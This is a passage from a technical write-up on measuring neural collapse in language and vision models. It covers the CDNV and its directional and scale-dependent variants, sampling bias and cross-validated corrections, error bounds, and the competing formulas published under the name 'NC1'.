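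The last layer can be unusual. In GPT-2, for example, a few dimensions with extreme values dominate it. Abrahao found that the token means in a category are more spread out when the context gives more information about which of the category's tokens comes next. When he repeated the analysis at the last layer, this relationship held in three of four models, but not in GPT-2.

A single dimension can greatly change the CDNV. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 in each of 767 coordinates, and each coordinate has a within-class variance of 1. The squared distance between the means and the total within-class variance are both 767, so the CDNV is 1. Adding one coordinate with a variance of 10,000 and the same mean in both classes raises the CDNV to 14. If the added coordinate instead has a variance of 1 and separates the class means by 100, the CDNV falls to 0.07.

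It is therefore worth reporting what share of the variance and of the squared distances comes from the largest few coordinates, and repeating the measurement without them. A more systematic option is the Mahalanobis distance, which weights directions by the inverse of the noise covariance. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) uses it for brain scans. Using the within-class covariance as the noise covariance divides each coordinate in the example by its within-class standard deviation. The noisy coordinate then has little effect, the coordinate that separates the classes keeps its full weight, and the CDNV returns to 1. But the output layer uses the unscaled coordinates, so the rescaled score describes how separable the classes are, not how they are arranged in the space the model uses.

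GPT-2 XL is a problem even one layer earlier, because its class means lie almost on one line. Abrahao marks it as a degenerate case. On the validation split, its cluster CDNV of 2.55 is the lowest of all 14 models, so ranking by cluster CDNV alone would make it the most collapsed.

### Why estimated means lie too far apart

Let s_c be the true within-class variance of class c, and let μ̂_c be the mean of n_c contexts drawn independently from the class. The error μ̂_c − μ_c is the average of n_c independent deviations, each with an expected squared length of s_c. Averaging n_c such deviations divides the expected squared length by n_c, so that of the error is s_c/n_c. The difference between two estimated means is the true difference plus the difference between the two errors. If D is the true distance and E denotes the average over many samples, then

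E‖μ̂_i − μ̂_j‖² = D² + s_i/n_i + s_j/n_j,

because the cross terms average to zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, derive the same kind of bias for recordings of brain activity, where measurement noise takes the place of variation between contexts. An experimental condition with fewer trials looks farther away from all the others.

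The variance has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The estimated mean lies closer to the sampled contexts than the true mean does, so σ_c² is too small, with an expected value of (1 − 1/n_c)s_c.

Both errors lower the CDNV. For two classes with the same variance s and the same count n, the true value is V = s/D², and the measured value is about

(1 − 1/n)V / (1 + 2V/n).

This replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, which is accurate when many dimensions contribute to the distance and the distance varies little between samples.

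| True CDNV | Measured with 5 contexts per class | With 50 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 83 |
| Identical classes | 2 | 24.5 | 499.5 |

The bias hardly matters for well-separated classes. But two identical classes, whose true CDNV is infinite, have an estimated CDNV of about (n − 1)/2, because the distance between their estimated means is entirely noise. With five contexts per class, true values of 10 and 100 are almost impossible to tell apart, and the score mostly reflects class size.

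Wu and Papyan's formulas do not require a minimum number of contexts per token, and they weight every pair of tokens equally when averaging. A token with only one context has a measured variance of zero, even if its contexts would vary widely in a larger text.

Weighting by count largely avoids the problem. Sampling noise moves about s_c per class from the within-class sum of squares to the between-class sum, whatever the class's size. With 24,403 token types and 25.6 million positions, the total moved is about 0.1% of the within-class sum. Abrahao's variance shares on the training split are therefore nearly free of this bias, but a pairwise score on the same data would not be.

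### Norms, cosines and nearest means

The same noise lengthens the centred class means. With many classes the error in the global mean is negligible, and

E‖μ̂_c − μ_G‖² ≈ ‖μ_c − μ_G‖² + s_c/n_c.

Rare tokens thus appear to lie farther from the centre. Abrahao does not report the size of this effect, but his variance shares allow a rough estimate. In Pythia-410M, 83.5% of the variance on the training split lies within token classes and 16.5% between them, so a typical within-class variance is about five times the squared norm of a typical centred mean. With 50 contexts, the noise adds about 10% to the squared norm and 5% to the norm. With five contexts, it would double the squared norm and increase the norm by 42%. For the seven models other than GPT-2 XL, the same calculation on the training split gives an increase in the norm of 4% to 9% at 50 contexts. The calculation assumes that rare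 tokens have typical variances and norms, which is uncertain because the published shares mainly describe frequent tokens.

Abrahao found that rarer tokens have longer centred means in all 14 models, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.38. Sampling noise also produces a negative correlation. Since he stored the variance and count of every class, he could subtract σ_c²/(n_c − 1) from each squared norm to see how much of the correlation remains.

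Cosines between class means shrink towards zero because independent noise lengthens the vectors but on average adds nothing to their dot product. If noise adds 10% to both squared norms, a cosine of 0.5 is measured as about 0.45. If it doubles them, the cosine is measured as 0.25. The class means of rare tokens therefore seem nearly orthogonal, as they also would if many classes were evenly spread. The cosine between a class mean and its unembedding row shrinks less, since the row has no sampling error. If noise doubles the mean's squared norm, a cosine of 0.5 falls to about 0.35.

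Small classes are also at a disadvantage when each context is assigned to the class with the nearest mean. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* calculates how much farther a new context of class i is, in squared distance, from the estimated mean of class j than from its own. With n contexts per class, the average difference is D² + (s_j − s_i)/n. With unequal counts, the same steps give D² + s_j/n_j − s_i/n_i. Suppose class i has five contexts and variance s_i = 10D², and class j has so many contexts that s_j/n_j is negligible. The average difference is about D² − 2D² = −D², so a new context of class i is on average closer to the estimated mean of class j than to its own.

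The bias reverses for contexts that were used to compute the mean, because each of them pulls the mean towards itself, so even two identical classes would look distinguishable. Wu and Papyan avoid this by computing the class means from training text and counting agreement on validation text.

### Subtracting the noise

The simplest correction estimates the noise terms and subtracts them:

D̂² = ‖μ̂_i − μ̂_j‖² − σ_i²/(n_i − 1) − σ_j²/(n_j − 1)

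The variances in the numerator of the CDNV also need correcting, by multiplying each σ_c² by n_c/(n_c − 1). Suppose the six contexts of the three-class example are a sample from a longer text. The squared distance between the means of A and B is 6² + 3² = 45, and each class has two contexts and a measured variance of 1. The corrected squared distance is 45 − 1 − 1 = 43 and each corrected variance is 2, so the CDNV rises from 0.022 to 0.047.

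This correction requires at least two contexts per class, and they must be independent of each other. It can give a negative squared distance if the classes are very close, but replacing negative values with zero would bring the upward bias back. The ratio for a single pair is useless when its denominator is near zero, so it is safer to average the variances and the corrected squared distances over many pairs before dividing.

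### Splitting the contexts into halves

Neuroscientists usually avoid the bias by using separate measurements. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), unequal noise can create apparent structure in a table of distances, and combining independent runs of an experiment prevents this. For class means, one divides the contexts into halves 1 and 2, computes both means in each half, and multiplies the differences:

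D̂² = (μ̂_i,1 − μ̂_j,1) · (μ̂_i,2 − μ̂_j,2)

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero and only D² remains. In the three-class example, suppose the first half contains (5, 0) from A and (−2, 4) from B, and the second half contains (3, 0) from A and (−2, 2) from B. The differences between A and B are (7, −4) and (5, −2), and their dot product is 43, the same as after subtraction. Similarly, the dot product of a class's two centred half-means estimates the squared norm of its centred mean without the upward bias.

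The correction increases random variation. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that when the data are split into M parts, the component of the variance that comes from noise multiplied by noise is M/(M − 1) times as large as for the uncorrected distance. This component doubles with two parts but rises by only 11% with ten.

*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) reduces the variation by also using the distances between different classes within the same half. On recordings of brain activity, this made the distances slightly more consistent between sessions. The paper also considers within-class correction, which takes the average squared distance between contexts of different classes and subtracts the average spread of pairs within each class. For A and B this again gives 47 − (4 + 4)/2 = 43. With squared Euclidean distances, within-class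 correction is algebraically identical to subtracting the noise terms.

Cosines and correlations have no equally clean correction. Caplette and Lippé criticise an earlier formula that divides by the product of two noisy estimates, which can be close to zero or negative, and therefore limits the result to between 0 and 2. Many sessions gave exactly 2, which made the measure look more reliable than it was. Their own formula is more accurate, but they state that removing all bias from correlation distances requires a model of the noise. Averaging the vectors before computing a cosine helps, whereas averaging many cosines between single noisy vectors reduces the variance but not the bias.

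### Equal samples and whole documents

Drawing the same number of contexts from every class removes differences in count, but not the bias itself. The noise term s_c/n still varies with the within-class variance, and the smallest class determines how much data the others lose. Equal samples are more useful at several sizes. If R is the measured CDNV of two classes with equal variance, the formula for the bias becomes

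(1 − 1/n)/R = 1/V + 2/n,

which is a straight line in 1/n. With a true value of 10, samples of 50 and 100 contexts give readings of 7.0 and 8.25. The left side is then 0.14 and 0.12, and the line through these two points reaches 0.10 at 1/n = 0, which recovers V = 10.

Contexts from the same document are correlated because they share a topic and a style, and neighbouring positions also share most of their preceding text. The calculations so far treat them as independent. Suppose a token occurs 50 times, ten times in each of five articles, and the correlation between the deviations of two contexts from the same article is 0.3. The noise variance of the class mean is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as for independent contexts, so the 50 contexts are equivalent to about 13.5 independent ones. If the other class has the same pattern in different articles, a true CDNV of 10 would be measured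 as 3.7, compared with 7.0 for independent contexts. Subtracting σ_c²/(n_c − 1) would remove only part of the noise. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and one would have to measure it for each model and corpus.

When two tokens occur in the same documents, their estimated means also share some error. This shared error cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so the tokens look closer than other pairs. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated this effect for brain recordings. They generated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours, and compared two hypotheses about which conditions belong together. Neither was true, but in about 77% of the simulations the usual comparison favoured the hypothesis that grouped neighbours. When they computed distances using independent parts of the data, the comparison favoured each hypothesis half the time.

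For text, the equivalent is to assign each whole document to one half before packing the documents into sequences. The product of differences then remains unbiased even if contexts within a half depend on each other. The refinement by Caplette and Lippé is unsuitable for this split because it assumes that the errors of different classes in the same half are unrelated, a weakness that within-class correction shares.

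Confidence intervals should also be computed by resampling whole documents. A bootstrap draws documents at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. The documents have to be split into halves before resampling, with separate draws in each half. Otherwise copies of one document can end up in both halves, and the errors in the two halves are no longer independent.

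## Spread relative to distance for each pair of classes

Two classes are easy to tell apart if each is compact compared with the gap between them. The CDNV puts this into one number per pair. With within-class variances s_i and s_j and a distance D between the two means, the original definition in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* is

CDNV = (s_i + s_j) / (2D²)

In the three-class example, every variance is 1. The squared distance between the means is 45 for A and B, 45 for A and C, and 36 for B and C. The CDNVs are therefore 1/45 = 0.022 for the two pairs that include A and 1/36 = 0.028 for B and C, and the mean over the three pairs is 0.024.

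At a CDNV of 1, contexts typically lie as far from their own class mean as the two means lie from each other. Two contexts drawn independently from a class with variance s have an average squared distance of 2s, and two from different classes have an average squared distance of D² + s_i + s_j. If the variances are equal, the between-class average is 1 + 1/(2 × CDNV) times the within-class average. This factor is 23.5 for A and B. Abrahao reports an average CDNV of 4.62 for ten clusters of tokens in Pythia-70M. At that value the factor is 1.11, so the average squared distance between contexts from different clusters is only 11% larger than between contexts from the same cluster.

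Published values follow three conventions. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* omits the 2 in the denominator of the original definition, which doubles every value. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2022) uses the variance of only one class, s_i/D², so each pair has two values. With variances of 9 and 1 and a squared distance of 100, the original definition gives 0.05, the version without the 2 gives 0.10, and the one-sided version gives 0.09 and 0.01. The average of the two one-sided values equals the original value. The values below follow the original definition unless stated otherwise.

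### What changes the CDNV and what does not

Adding the same vector to every representation shifts all the class means equally and leaves the CDNV unchanged, so centring is unnecessary. Rotating the space preserves all distances, so it doesn't change the CDNV either. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies both the variances and the squared distances by 100, so the factor cancels.

Stretching a single direction can change the CDNV. If the second coordinate in the example is stretched tenfold, the variance of B rises to 100 and its squared distance from A rises to 936, so the CDNV of A and B rises from 0.022 to 0.054. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold instead lowers the CDNV of A and B from 0.022 to 0.014. The CDNV of B and C stays at 0.028 in both cases because their spread and the distance between them lie in the same direction, so both grow together or stay fixed.

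The output layer can undo such a stretch. Multiplying the second coordinate of every representation by ten and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding row by ten leaves all logits unchanged. Two language models can therefore make identical predictions and have different CDNVs.

### From CDNV to classification error

The CDNV limits how often a nearest-class-mean rule can fail. Take two classes whose means are known exactly, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points from μ_i to μ_j. A context h of class i is closer to the wrong mean exactly when

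(h − μ_i) · u > D/2,

that is, when it lies more than halfway towards the other class. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with mean zero and variance v is at least t away from zero with probability at most v/t². The variance along u cannot exceed s_i, so the error for class i is at most 4s_i/D². Averaged over the two classes, the error is at most four times the CDNV.

In practice one has to estimate the means from n labelled examples per class, and there may be more than two classes. For K equally frequent classes, *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* proves

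expected error ≤ 16 (K − 1) (1 + 1/n) × average CDNV.

The factor K − 1 comes from adding the probabilities of confusing a context with each of the other classes. The term 1/n comes from errors in the estimated means, which have variance s/n. The 1 in front of it comes from the spread of the context being classified, which more examples do not reduce. The constant is 16 instead of 4 because the proof divides the distance between the means into separate allowances for the context and for the estimated means.

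The bound is very loose. In the three-class example the nearest-mean rule makes no mistakes, but even with unlimited examples the bound on its error rate is 16 × 2 × 0.024 = 0.77, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. For the bound to fall below 1 on the 29,233 token classes of TinyStories, the average CDNV would have to be below about two millionths.

Much of the looseness comes from ignoring the direction of the variance. If each class is spherically symmetric in d dimensions, only a fraction 1/d of its variance lies along the line to the other mean, and the paper replaces 1 + 1/n with 1/d + 1/n. For spherical Gaussian classes, its bound is exponentially small in d/CDNV. If two such classes have equal variance and known means, the exact error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ½√(d/CDNV). At a CDNV of 1, this is 24% in two dimensions but about 3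 in 10 million in 100 dimensions. Networks of different widths can therefore have the same CDNV but very different error rates.

Classification can also be perfect when the CDNV is above zero. Galanti and colleagues give an example with two classes in the plane, centred at (−r, 0) and (r, 0). If the points of each class lie evenly on a circle of radius r/2 around its centre, the variance is r²/4, the squared distance between the centres is 4r² and the CDNV is 1/16. Every point is closer to its own centre than to the other by at least r. The general bound on the error is 1 + 1/n, and the version for symmetric classes is 1/2 + 1/n, so both are always above the 50% error of random guessing. A direct argument gives a much tighter bound. Because of the margin of r, a mistake requires the errors of the two estimated means to add up to at least r, which happens with probability at most 1/n.

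Experiments support a looser link between CDNV and error. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* trained image classifiers on between 5 and 60 classes and then tested them on unseen classes. With more training classes, the CDNV of the training classes rose because the task was harder, but the CDNV of the new classes fell, and accuracy on the new classes after a few labelled examples rose. Adding training classes changed both the CDNV and the accuracy on new classes, so the experiment does not establish that the lower CDNV caused the higher accuracy.

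### Counting only the spread between the means

Since only movement along the line between two means can change the nearest-mean decision, one can drop all other variance from the numerator. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call the result the directional CDNV. For class i towards class j it is

directional CDNV = uᵀΣ_i u / D²,

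where Σ_i is the covariance matrix of class i and uᵀΣ_i u is its variance along u.

In the example, the line from A to B runs 6 units to the left and 3 up. The points of A vary only horizontally, with variance 1, and 36/45 = 0.8 of that variance lies along the line. The directional CDNV from A towards B is therefore 0.8/45 = 0.018. The points of B vary only vertically, so the share along the line is 9/45 = 0.2 and the directional CDNV from B towards A is 0.004. B and C vary only along the line that joins them, so their directional CDNV is 0.028 in both directions, the same as their ordinary CDNV.

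The directional CDNV has the same invariances as the ordinary CDNV. It never exceeds the one-sided CDNV s_i/D², and for a spherical class it is smaller by a factor of d.

When the means are known, the argument with Chebyshev's inequality now gives an error of at most 4V, where V is the directional CDNV. According to *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, no constant smaller than four is possible without further assumptions about the shape of the classes. The reason is that Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, limits the error to 4V/(1 + 4V). Some distributions reach this limit, and for small V it is almost exactly 4V. For V = 1/16 the limit is 20%. A class reaches it when one fifth of its contexts lie exactly halfway to the other mean and the remaining four fifths lie at a distance of D/8 on the far side of their own mean.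 The average position is then zero, the variance along the line is D²/16, and the fifth on the boundary count as errors in the proof.

With estimated means, the ordinary CDNV returns as a correction. Luthra and colleagues first proved, for at least ten examples per class, that

expected error ≤ (K − 1) (14 × average directional CDNV + 28.5/n × average CDNV).

The 2026 paper reduces the constant from 14 to 4. Its correction terms depend mainly on the CDNV and its square, both divided by n. Another term, for classes with extreme outliers, shrinks as 1/n³. The table gives all three bounds for two classes with equal variance, no outliers, a CDNV of 1 and a directional CDNV of 1/16 in both directions.

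| Upper bound on the error | 100 examples per class | 1,000 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* | 16.2 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Luthra and colleagues | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

For two classes, only the newest bound falls below 50% and so guarantees better results than guessing. As the number of examples grows, this bound approaches a level set by the directional CDNV, and the ordinary CDNV determines how many examples that takes. The 2026 paper compared its bound with real errors, using frozen image networks and random pairs of classes from mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. With moderate numbers of examples, its bound fell below 50%, while the 2025 bound stayed above. Both bounds grow with the number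 of classes, so they remain uninformative for a whole vocabulary.

A high directional CDNV does not establish that the network confuses two classes. The line between the means is the relevant direction for a nearest-mean rule, but an output layer can use any direction. Suppose class i consists of the points (5, 5) and (−5, −5), and class j of (6, 5) and (−4, −5). The means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the directional CDNV is 25. The nearest-mean rule misclassifies half of the points. But the first coordinate minus the second is 0 for every point of class i and 1 for every point of class j, so a linear layer can separate the classes without error.

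The directional version also does not remove the effect of ambiguous text. In the earlier calculation with two types of context, all representations and class means lie on one line, so all the spread that ambiguity causes is in the direction the metric measures. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the directional and ordinary CDNV are both 0.75. The nearest-mean rule then mislabels a quarter of the contexts, as would the best possible rule.

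### Directional collapse without labels

The difference between the two metrics is largest in self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels. A contrastive method, for example, trains the network to give altered copies of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. It doesn't directly train the network to give all images of a class the same representation.

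Luthra and colleagues tracked both metrics while training such networks on photographs. The directional CDNV fell by about a factor of ten, but the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. Both metrics fell strongly in a second version, which used labels only to avoid pushing images of the same class apart. With 100 labelled examples per class from mini-ImageNet, the nearest-mean rule reached 69.0% accuracy on the network trained without labels and 79.8% on the one that used them. The network trained without labels was therefore still useful for classification despite its fairly high ordinary CDNV, though the network with more compact classes did better.

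*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* repeated the measurement for four quite different training methods. SimCLR is contrastive, VICReg keeps the coordinates varied and uncorrelated, MAE reconstructs hidden parts of an image, and DINO-v2 trains one network to match another. Over 1,000 passes through mini-ImageNet, the directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13. The ordinary CDNV decreased only a little, and in some runs it rose for a while. Merging the 100 classes into ten broad groups, such as birds and dogs, gave the same pattern.

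A low directional value is unsurprising in a space with many dimensions, because even a spherical class has only a small part of its variance along any one line. The change during training is more informative. The high values at the start suggest that the class means differed along directions in which all images varied a lot. By the end, most of the remaining variance was perpendicular to the lines between the means.

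This arrangement allows one representation to serve several classifications at once. Suppose the inputs have two independent binary labels, such as red or blue and circle or square. Let D_1 be the distance between the colour means, D_2 the distance between the shape means, and q the cosine of the angle between the two lines. Changing the shape moves an input by D_2 q along the colour line. Each colour contains both shapes equally often, which adds a variance of (D_2 q)²/4 along that line. The directional CDNV for colour is therefore at least (D_2 q)²/(4D_1²). Rearranged, this gives

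|q| ≤ 2 (D_1/D_2) √(directional CDNV for colour).

With equal distances and a directional CDNV of 0.01, the cosine is at most 0.2, so the lines are nearly at right angles. The 2026 paper proves a version of this bound for any number of balanced classes. It also reports an experiment with a network trained on artificial images that varied in colour, background, shape and size. The typical cosine between lines from different labels fell towards zero during training.

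### Dividing by the squared distance twice

Wu and Papyan use a variant for language models that divides by the squared distance a second time:

(s_i + s_j) / (2D⁴)

They chose it to give less weight to well-separated pairs and more to pairs of tokens that are easy to confuse. In the example, the values are 1/45² = 0.00049 for the pairs that include A and 1/36² = 0.00077 for B and C. The pair B and C now scores 56% higher than the other pairs, compared with 25% higher under the original definition.

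However, the variant depends on the scale of the representations. A variance is a squared length and D⁴ is a length to the fourth power, so their ratio is an inverse squared length, and multiplying all representations by 10 divides it by 100. A network could make this change and divide its unembedding rows by 10 without changing its predictions. The original measure would stay the same, but the variant would fall by a factor of 100, which would look like collapse.

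This matters most when comparing networks of different widths. Wider networks produce vectors with more coordinates, so if each coordinate keeps the same typical variance and the same typical difference between classes, s and D² both grow in proportion to the width. The CDNV then stays the same, but the variant shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. Wu and Papyan trained models with 64 to 1,024 dimensions, so width alone could lower the variant by a factor of 16.

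Abrahao says the variant misled him in an earlier version of his work, which he withdrew before review. In that version, he reported that within-class variance improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model and that it ranked the models exactly by how well they predicted text. The smallest model has 512 dimensions and the largest has 4,096, and he attributes a factor of (4,096/512)² = 64 to this difference alone. That calculation assumes that distances grow in proportion to the width. If they grow with its square root, as they do when the coordinates keep their typical size, the width explains only a factor of 8, and other differences in scale have to explain more of the improvement.

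Either way, the trend disappeared when he returned to the original definition. The average CDNVs between ten clusters were 4.62, 4.57, 4.58, 9.41, 5.12, 5.05 and 8.05 for seven Pythia models, ordered from smallest to largest. The rank correlation with model size is +0.64, so larger models look slightly less collapsed, if anything, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size is also compatible with no trend.

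The earlier version included a control, but it used the same formula and so had the same problem with units. The control repeated the analysis with parts of speech in place of clusters and found the same improvement, which seemed to rule out an artefact of the clustering. Under the original definition, the correlations for parts of speech are +0.46 in Pythia and +1.0 in the three Qwen2.5 models, again in the opposite direction. Multiplying all representations by a constant and recomputing the score would have been a more direct check.

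Multiplying the variant by the mean squared distance over all pairs keeps the emphasis on close pairs but removes the units, so the values no longer depend on the overall scale. In the example, this mean is 42, and the values become 0.021 for the pairs that include A and 0.032 for the pair B and C.

### From pairs to a single score

With K classes there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The 29,233 token classes in TinyStories form about 427 million, and the 248,320 output rows of Qwen3.5 4B would form about 31 billion. The ordinary CDNV is still manageable, because it needs only one mean and one variance per class. One can compute the squared distances in blocks from

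D² = ‖μ_i‖² + ‖μ_j‖² − 2 μ_i · μ_j

and add up the results without storing them. The directional version is much more expensive. It needs the full covariance matrix of each class, which for 29,233 classes and 768 dimensions would take about 69 gigabytes at four bytes per number. It is more practical to draw a few thousand pairs at random and measure the variance only along the lines between their means.

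A few pairs whose means almost coincide can dominate an equal-weight average like that of Wu and Papyan, because the squared distance is in the denominator. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, each with variance 1, and the squared distance between means is 1 for every pair except one, where it is 0.000001. The CDNV is 1 million for that pair and 1 for each of the other 499,499. That one pair raises the average from 1 to about 3. Under the variant with D⁴, it raises the average from 1 to about 2 million.

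Class means can nearly coincide even when they are measured correctly. Two spellings of the same word, such as "grey" and "gray", can follow almost the same contexts, and a good model should then represent those contexts alike. Galanti and colleagues raise a similar theoretical problem. If there are infinitely many possible classes and the representations have limited length, some class means must lie arbitrarily close together. The expected CDNV of two random classes can then be very large or even infinite although the classification error is small, so their later bounds for new classes no longer use it.

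The median is barely affected by a few extreme pairs. But it can also stay low when a large minority of pairs are confusable, so it is best reported with a high percentile, such as the 99th. Another option is to average 4V/(1 + 4V), where V is the directional CDNV. This is the largest possible error for the pair when the means are known, and since it never exceeds 1, no single pair can dominate the average.

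One can also divide the average variance by the average squared distance. In the example this gives 1/42 = 0.0238, close to the mean CDNV of 0.0241. In the case with 1,000 classes it gives 1.0 instead of 3. This ratio of averages is also safer in small samples. But a few classes far from all others can raise the average distance and hide confusion among the rest.

Equal weights also let rare tokens dominate the average. If 2,500 of 29,233 tokens made up 75% of the text, as the most frequent words did in Chung and Kim's web-page data, pairs of two such tokens would be only 0.7% of all pairs. Weighting each pair by the product of its tokens' frequencies would raise their share to about 56%. The equal-weight average describes how the model arranges its vocabulary, while the frequency-weighted average describes two tokens picked at random from text and relies less on poorly estimated means. The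 two averages can rank a pair of models differently if one model separates common tokens better and the other separates rare tokens better.

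## Covariance ratios and variance shares over all classes

Whole-dataset scores are computed from the within-class covariance Σ_W and the between-class covariance Σ_B, which describe all classes at once. Unlike an average over pairs of classes, they don't require deciding how to weight each of several hundred million pairs. For a model with 2,560 dimensions, each matrix takes only about 26 megabytes at four bytes per number.

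### Four scores for the three-class example

Write diag(a, b) for the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the three-class example, only the two points of A vary horizontally around their class mean, so the horizontal within-class variance is 2/6 = 1/3. The full matrices are

Σ_W = diag(1/3, 2/3)

Σ_B = diag(8, 6)

Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B = diag(25/3, 20/3)

where Σ_T is the total covariance. Four common scores follow from them. Tr stands for the trace and † for the pseudo-inverse, which here is the ordinary inverse.

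| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of traces | Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) | 1/14 = 0.071 |
| Within-class share | Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T) | 1/15 = 0.067 |
| Covariance ratio | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) | (1/3)/8 + (2/3)/6 = 0.153 |
| Variability Collapse Index (VCI) | 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B) | 1 − (0.96 + 0.90)/2 = 0.070 |

*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) introduced the VCI. All four scores are zero when every class has shrunk to a point.

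The first two measures add up the variance over all directions before dividing, and they are closely related to the pairwise CDNV. For classes of equal size, the average squared distance between two class means is 2K/(K − 1) times Tr(Σ_B), which gives 3 × 14 = 42 in the example. Dividing the average variance by the average squared distance therefore gives (K − 1)/(2K) times the ratio of traces, which is about half that ratio when there are many classes.

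The other two scores, the covariance ratio and the VCI, compute a ratio for each direction before combining directions. Let r_j be the within-class variance along direction j divided by the between-class variance along it, so r_1 = 1/24 and r_2 = 1/9. The covariance ratio is the sum of the r_j. The VCI is the average of r_j/(1 + r_j), which here is the average of 0.04 and 0.10. These formulas also hold for matrices that are not diagonal, as long as Σ_B has an inverse, because one can then choose coordinates in which both matrices are diagonal.

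Two changes to the data show the difference. One multiplies the second coordinate by 10. The other replaces each point with two copies, at +10 and −10 in a new third coordinate, which adds a within-class variance of 100 and leaves the class means unchanged.

| Score | Original | Second coordinate stretched | Noisy coordinate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of traces | 0.071 | 0.110 | 7.2 |
| Within-class share | 0.067 | 0.099 | 0.88 |
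| Covariance ratio | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| VCI | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

A few dimensions with extreme values, such as those in the last layer of GPT-2, can thus determine the first two scores almost alone.

### One name for several formulas

Many papers call their variability score "NC1", after the first property of neural collapse, but the formula varies. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) uses the covariance ratio divided by the number of classes, K, which gives 0.051 in the example. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses the same formula and attributes it to Papyan and colleagues. NC1 is the within-class share in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli,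 2025) and the ratio of traces in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026).

The within-class share and the ratio of traces are nearly equal when both are small. The ratio is much larger than the share when most of the variance lies within classes, as it does in language models. For example, a share of 0.83 corresponds to a ratio of about 5. The ratio grows without limit as the share approaches its maximum of 1.

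The ratio of traces can be much larger than the covariance ratio, even near full collapse. For example, a network might have ten classes in 512 dimensions, with class means that form a simplex ETF and equal within-class variance in every direction. The means vary in only nine dimensions, so the covariance ratio excludes the within-class variance in the other 503. Each r_j is 9/512 times the ratio of traces. Adding nine of them and dividing by K = 10 gives 0.016 times the ratio of traces. Rupa counts a network with ReLU activation as collapsed once the ratio of traces falls below 0.01, and uses 0.05 for some other activations and for shallow networks. In this example, the threshold of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.00016 on Hong and Ling's scale.

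A paper's printed formula may not show how its reported covariance ratios were computed. Xu and Liu define the ratio without dividing by K. For a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they list a covariance ratio of 11.46 and a VCI of 0.720. If 11.46 were the sum over all 999 directions, the average r_j would be m = 0.0115. The VCI can be at most m/(1 + m), so it could not exceed 0.011. The two numbers are compatible if 11.46 is the sum divided by K. A cut-off that discards most of the directions could also explain the mismatch.

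### Inverting the between-class covariance

The covariance ratio needs the inverse of Σ_B, which often does not exist. The difficulty arises in four steps:

1. The K centred class means satisfy one linear equation, since their weighted sum is zero. They span at most K − 1 dimensions, so Σ_B has rank at most K − 1. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, at least 503 of its eigenvalues are zero.
2. The pseudo-inverse replaces each non-zero eigenvalue λ with 1/λ and leaves the zeros as they are. The score then covers only the directions in which the class means differ.
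3. Rounding errors turn the exact zeros into tiny non-zero numbers, whose inverses are enormous. Software therefore treats every eigenvalue below some cut-off as zero. Xu and Liu point out that a suitable cut-off can depend on the architecture, the dataset and the training algorithm, so someone has to choose it by hand.
4. Keeping exactly the largest K − 1 eigenvalues removes the rounding errors but not the small genuine eigenvalues. In Xu and Liu's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the 999th eigenvalue is about 0.002, far below the typical size of the others. A within-class variance of only 0.01 along that direction would add 5 to the sum.

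Directions in which the classes hardly differ can therefore dominate the covariance ratio, although they matter least for telling the classes apart. If the true class means do not differ at all along a direction, the measured between-class variance there is only sampling noise. With n independent examples per class, such a direction adds about n − 1 to the score, so collecting more data raises the score.

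The VCI inverts Σ_T instead. In the ImageNet experiment, the eigenvalues of Σ_T are larger and more even because they include the within-class variance. A direction with r_j = 1,000 adds 1,000 to the covariance ratio but counts as 0.999 in the VCI, where a direction with r_j = 10 counts as 0.91. Computing the VCI still requires the rank of Σ_B, which Xu and Liu set to the smaller of K − 1 and the number of dimensions. A small error in the rank changes the result only slightly.

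### When a linear map changes the score

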